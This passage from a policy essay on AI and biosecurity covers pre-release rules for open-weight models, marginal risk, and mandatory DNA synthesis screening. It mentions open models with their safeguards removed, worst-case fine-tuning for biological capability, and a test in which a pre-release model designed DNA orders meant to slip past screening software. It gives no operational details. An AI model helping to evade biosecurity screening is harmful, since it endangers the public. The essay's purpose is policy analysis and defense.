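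For open-weight models, such a rule would have to apply before publication, because afterwards there is nothing to suspend. It would also need a different test. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes judging an open model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it after retraining, so an open model would count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a hosted one. OpenAI did something similar before releasing gpt-oss. According to its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, it trained the model to be as capable as possible at biological threats, and the model still did worse than the hosted model o3.

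Regulators could also assess how much risk each release adds beyond what is already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this marginal risk, and cautions that many small increases can add up to a large one.

A US law could bind OpenAI and Meta, but it couldn't stop Z.ai from publishing a model in Beijing. China's own rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, cited in The Next Web. Even the White House's voluntary framework for American models reportedly leaves out open ones. Still, Chinese developers show some concern about the danger. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the model's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. That delay was short, but it shows that a developer of open models can postpone a release if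 it wants to.

American law could reach the companies that run open models for paying customers, and *Guardrails Under Test* recommends placing obligations on them. These companies could run classifiers and keep logs much as Anthropic does. These measures would cover people who can't run a large model themselves, probably including most novices, but not a state or a well-funded group, which would buy its own hardware.

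### Screening DNA orders

Many biological projects need DNA made to order. The companies that make it can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and refuse suspicious orders. This screening happens outside AI, so it works the same whether an attacker's plan came from Fable 5, an open model with its safeguards removed, or a textbook.

In the United States this screening is voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen their orders, but other companies have no equivalent obligation. Four days after the Fable 5 order, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft AI asked Congress to require DNA and RNA suppliers to screen orders, verify customers and keep records, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Five Days, Two Biosecurity Moves* (2026). The request is sensible, though it also suits these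 companies because it puts the burden on another industry. Congress is also considering a bipartisan biosecurity bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) calls the bill the most significant policy development of the period.

If half of the attacks in the earlier example needed made-to-order DNA and screening stopped four-fifths of those, screening would prevent 0.2 attacks a year. A perfect safeguard with a six-month lead would prevent 0.25 attacks in total for that level of ability. Screening would therefore have prevented more attacks after 15 months, and it would keep working after open models had caught up.

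Screening does nothing about chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, or about someone who grows a pathogen from a natural sample. AI may also weaken screening. SecureBio tests whether models can design orders that screening software would miss, and the pre-release GPT-5.5 performed strongly, although it fully or partly refused 23% of the time. Suppliers would have to update their software as models improved, and hosted models would need to refuse to help evade it. An open model with its safeguards removed would not refuse, so suppliers should test their screening against the best open models as well as the hosted ones.
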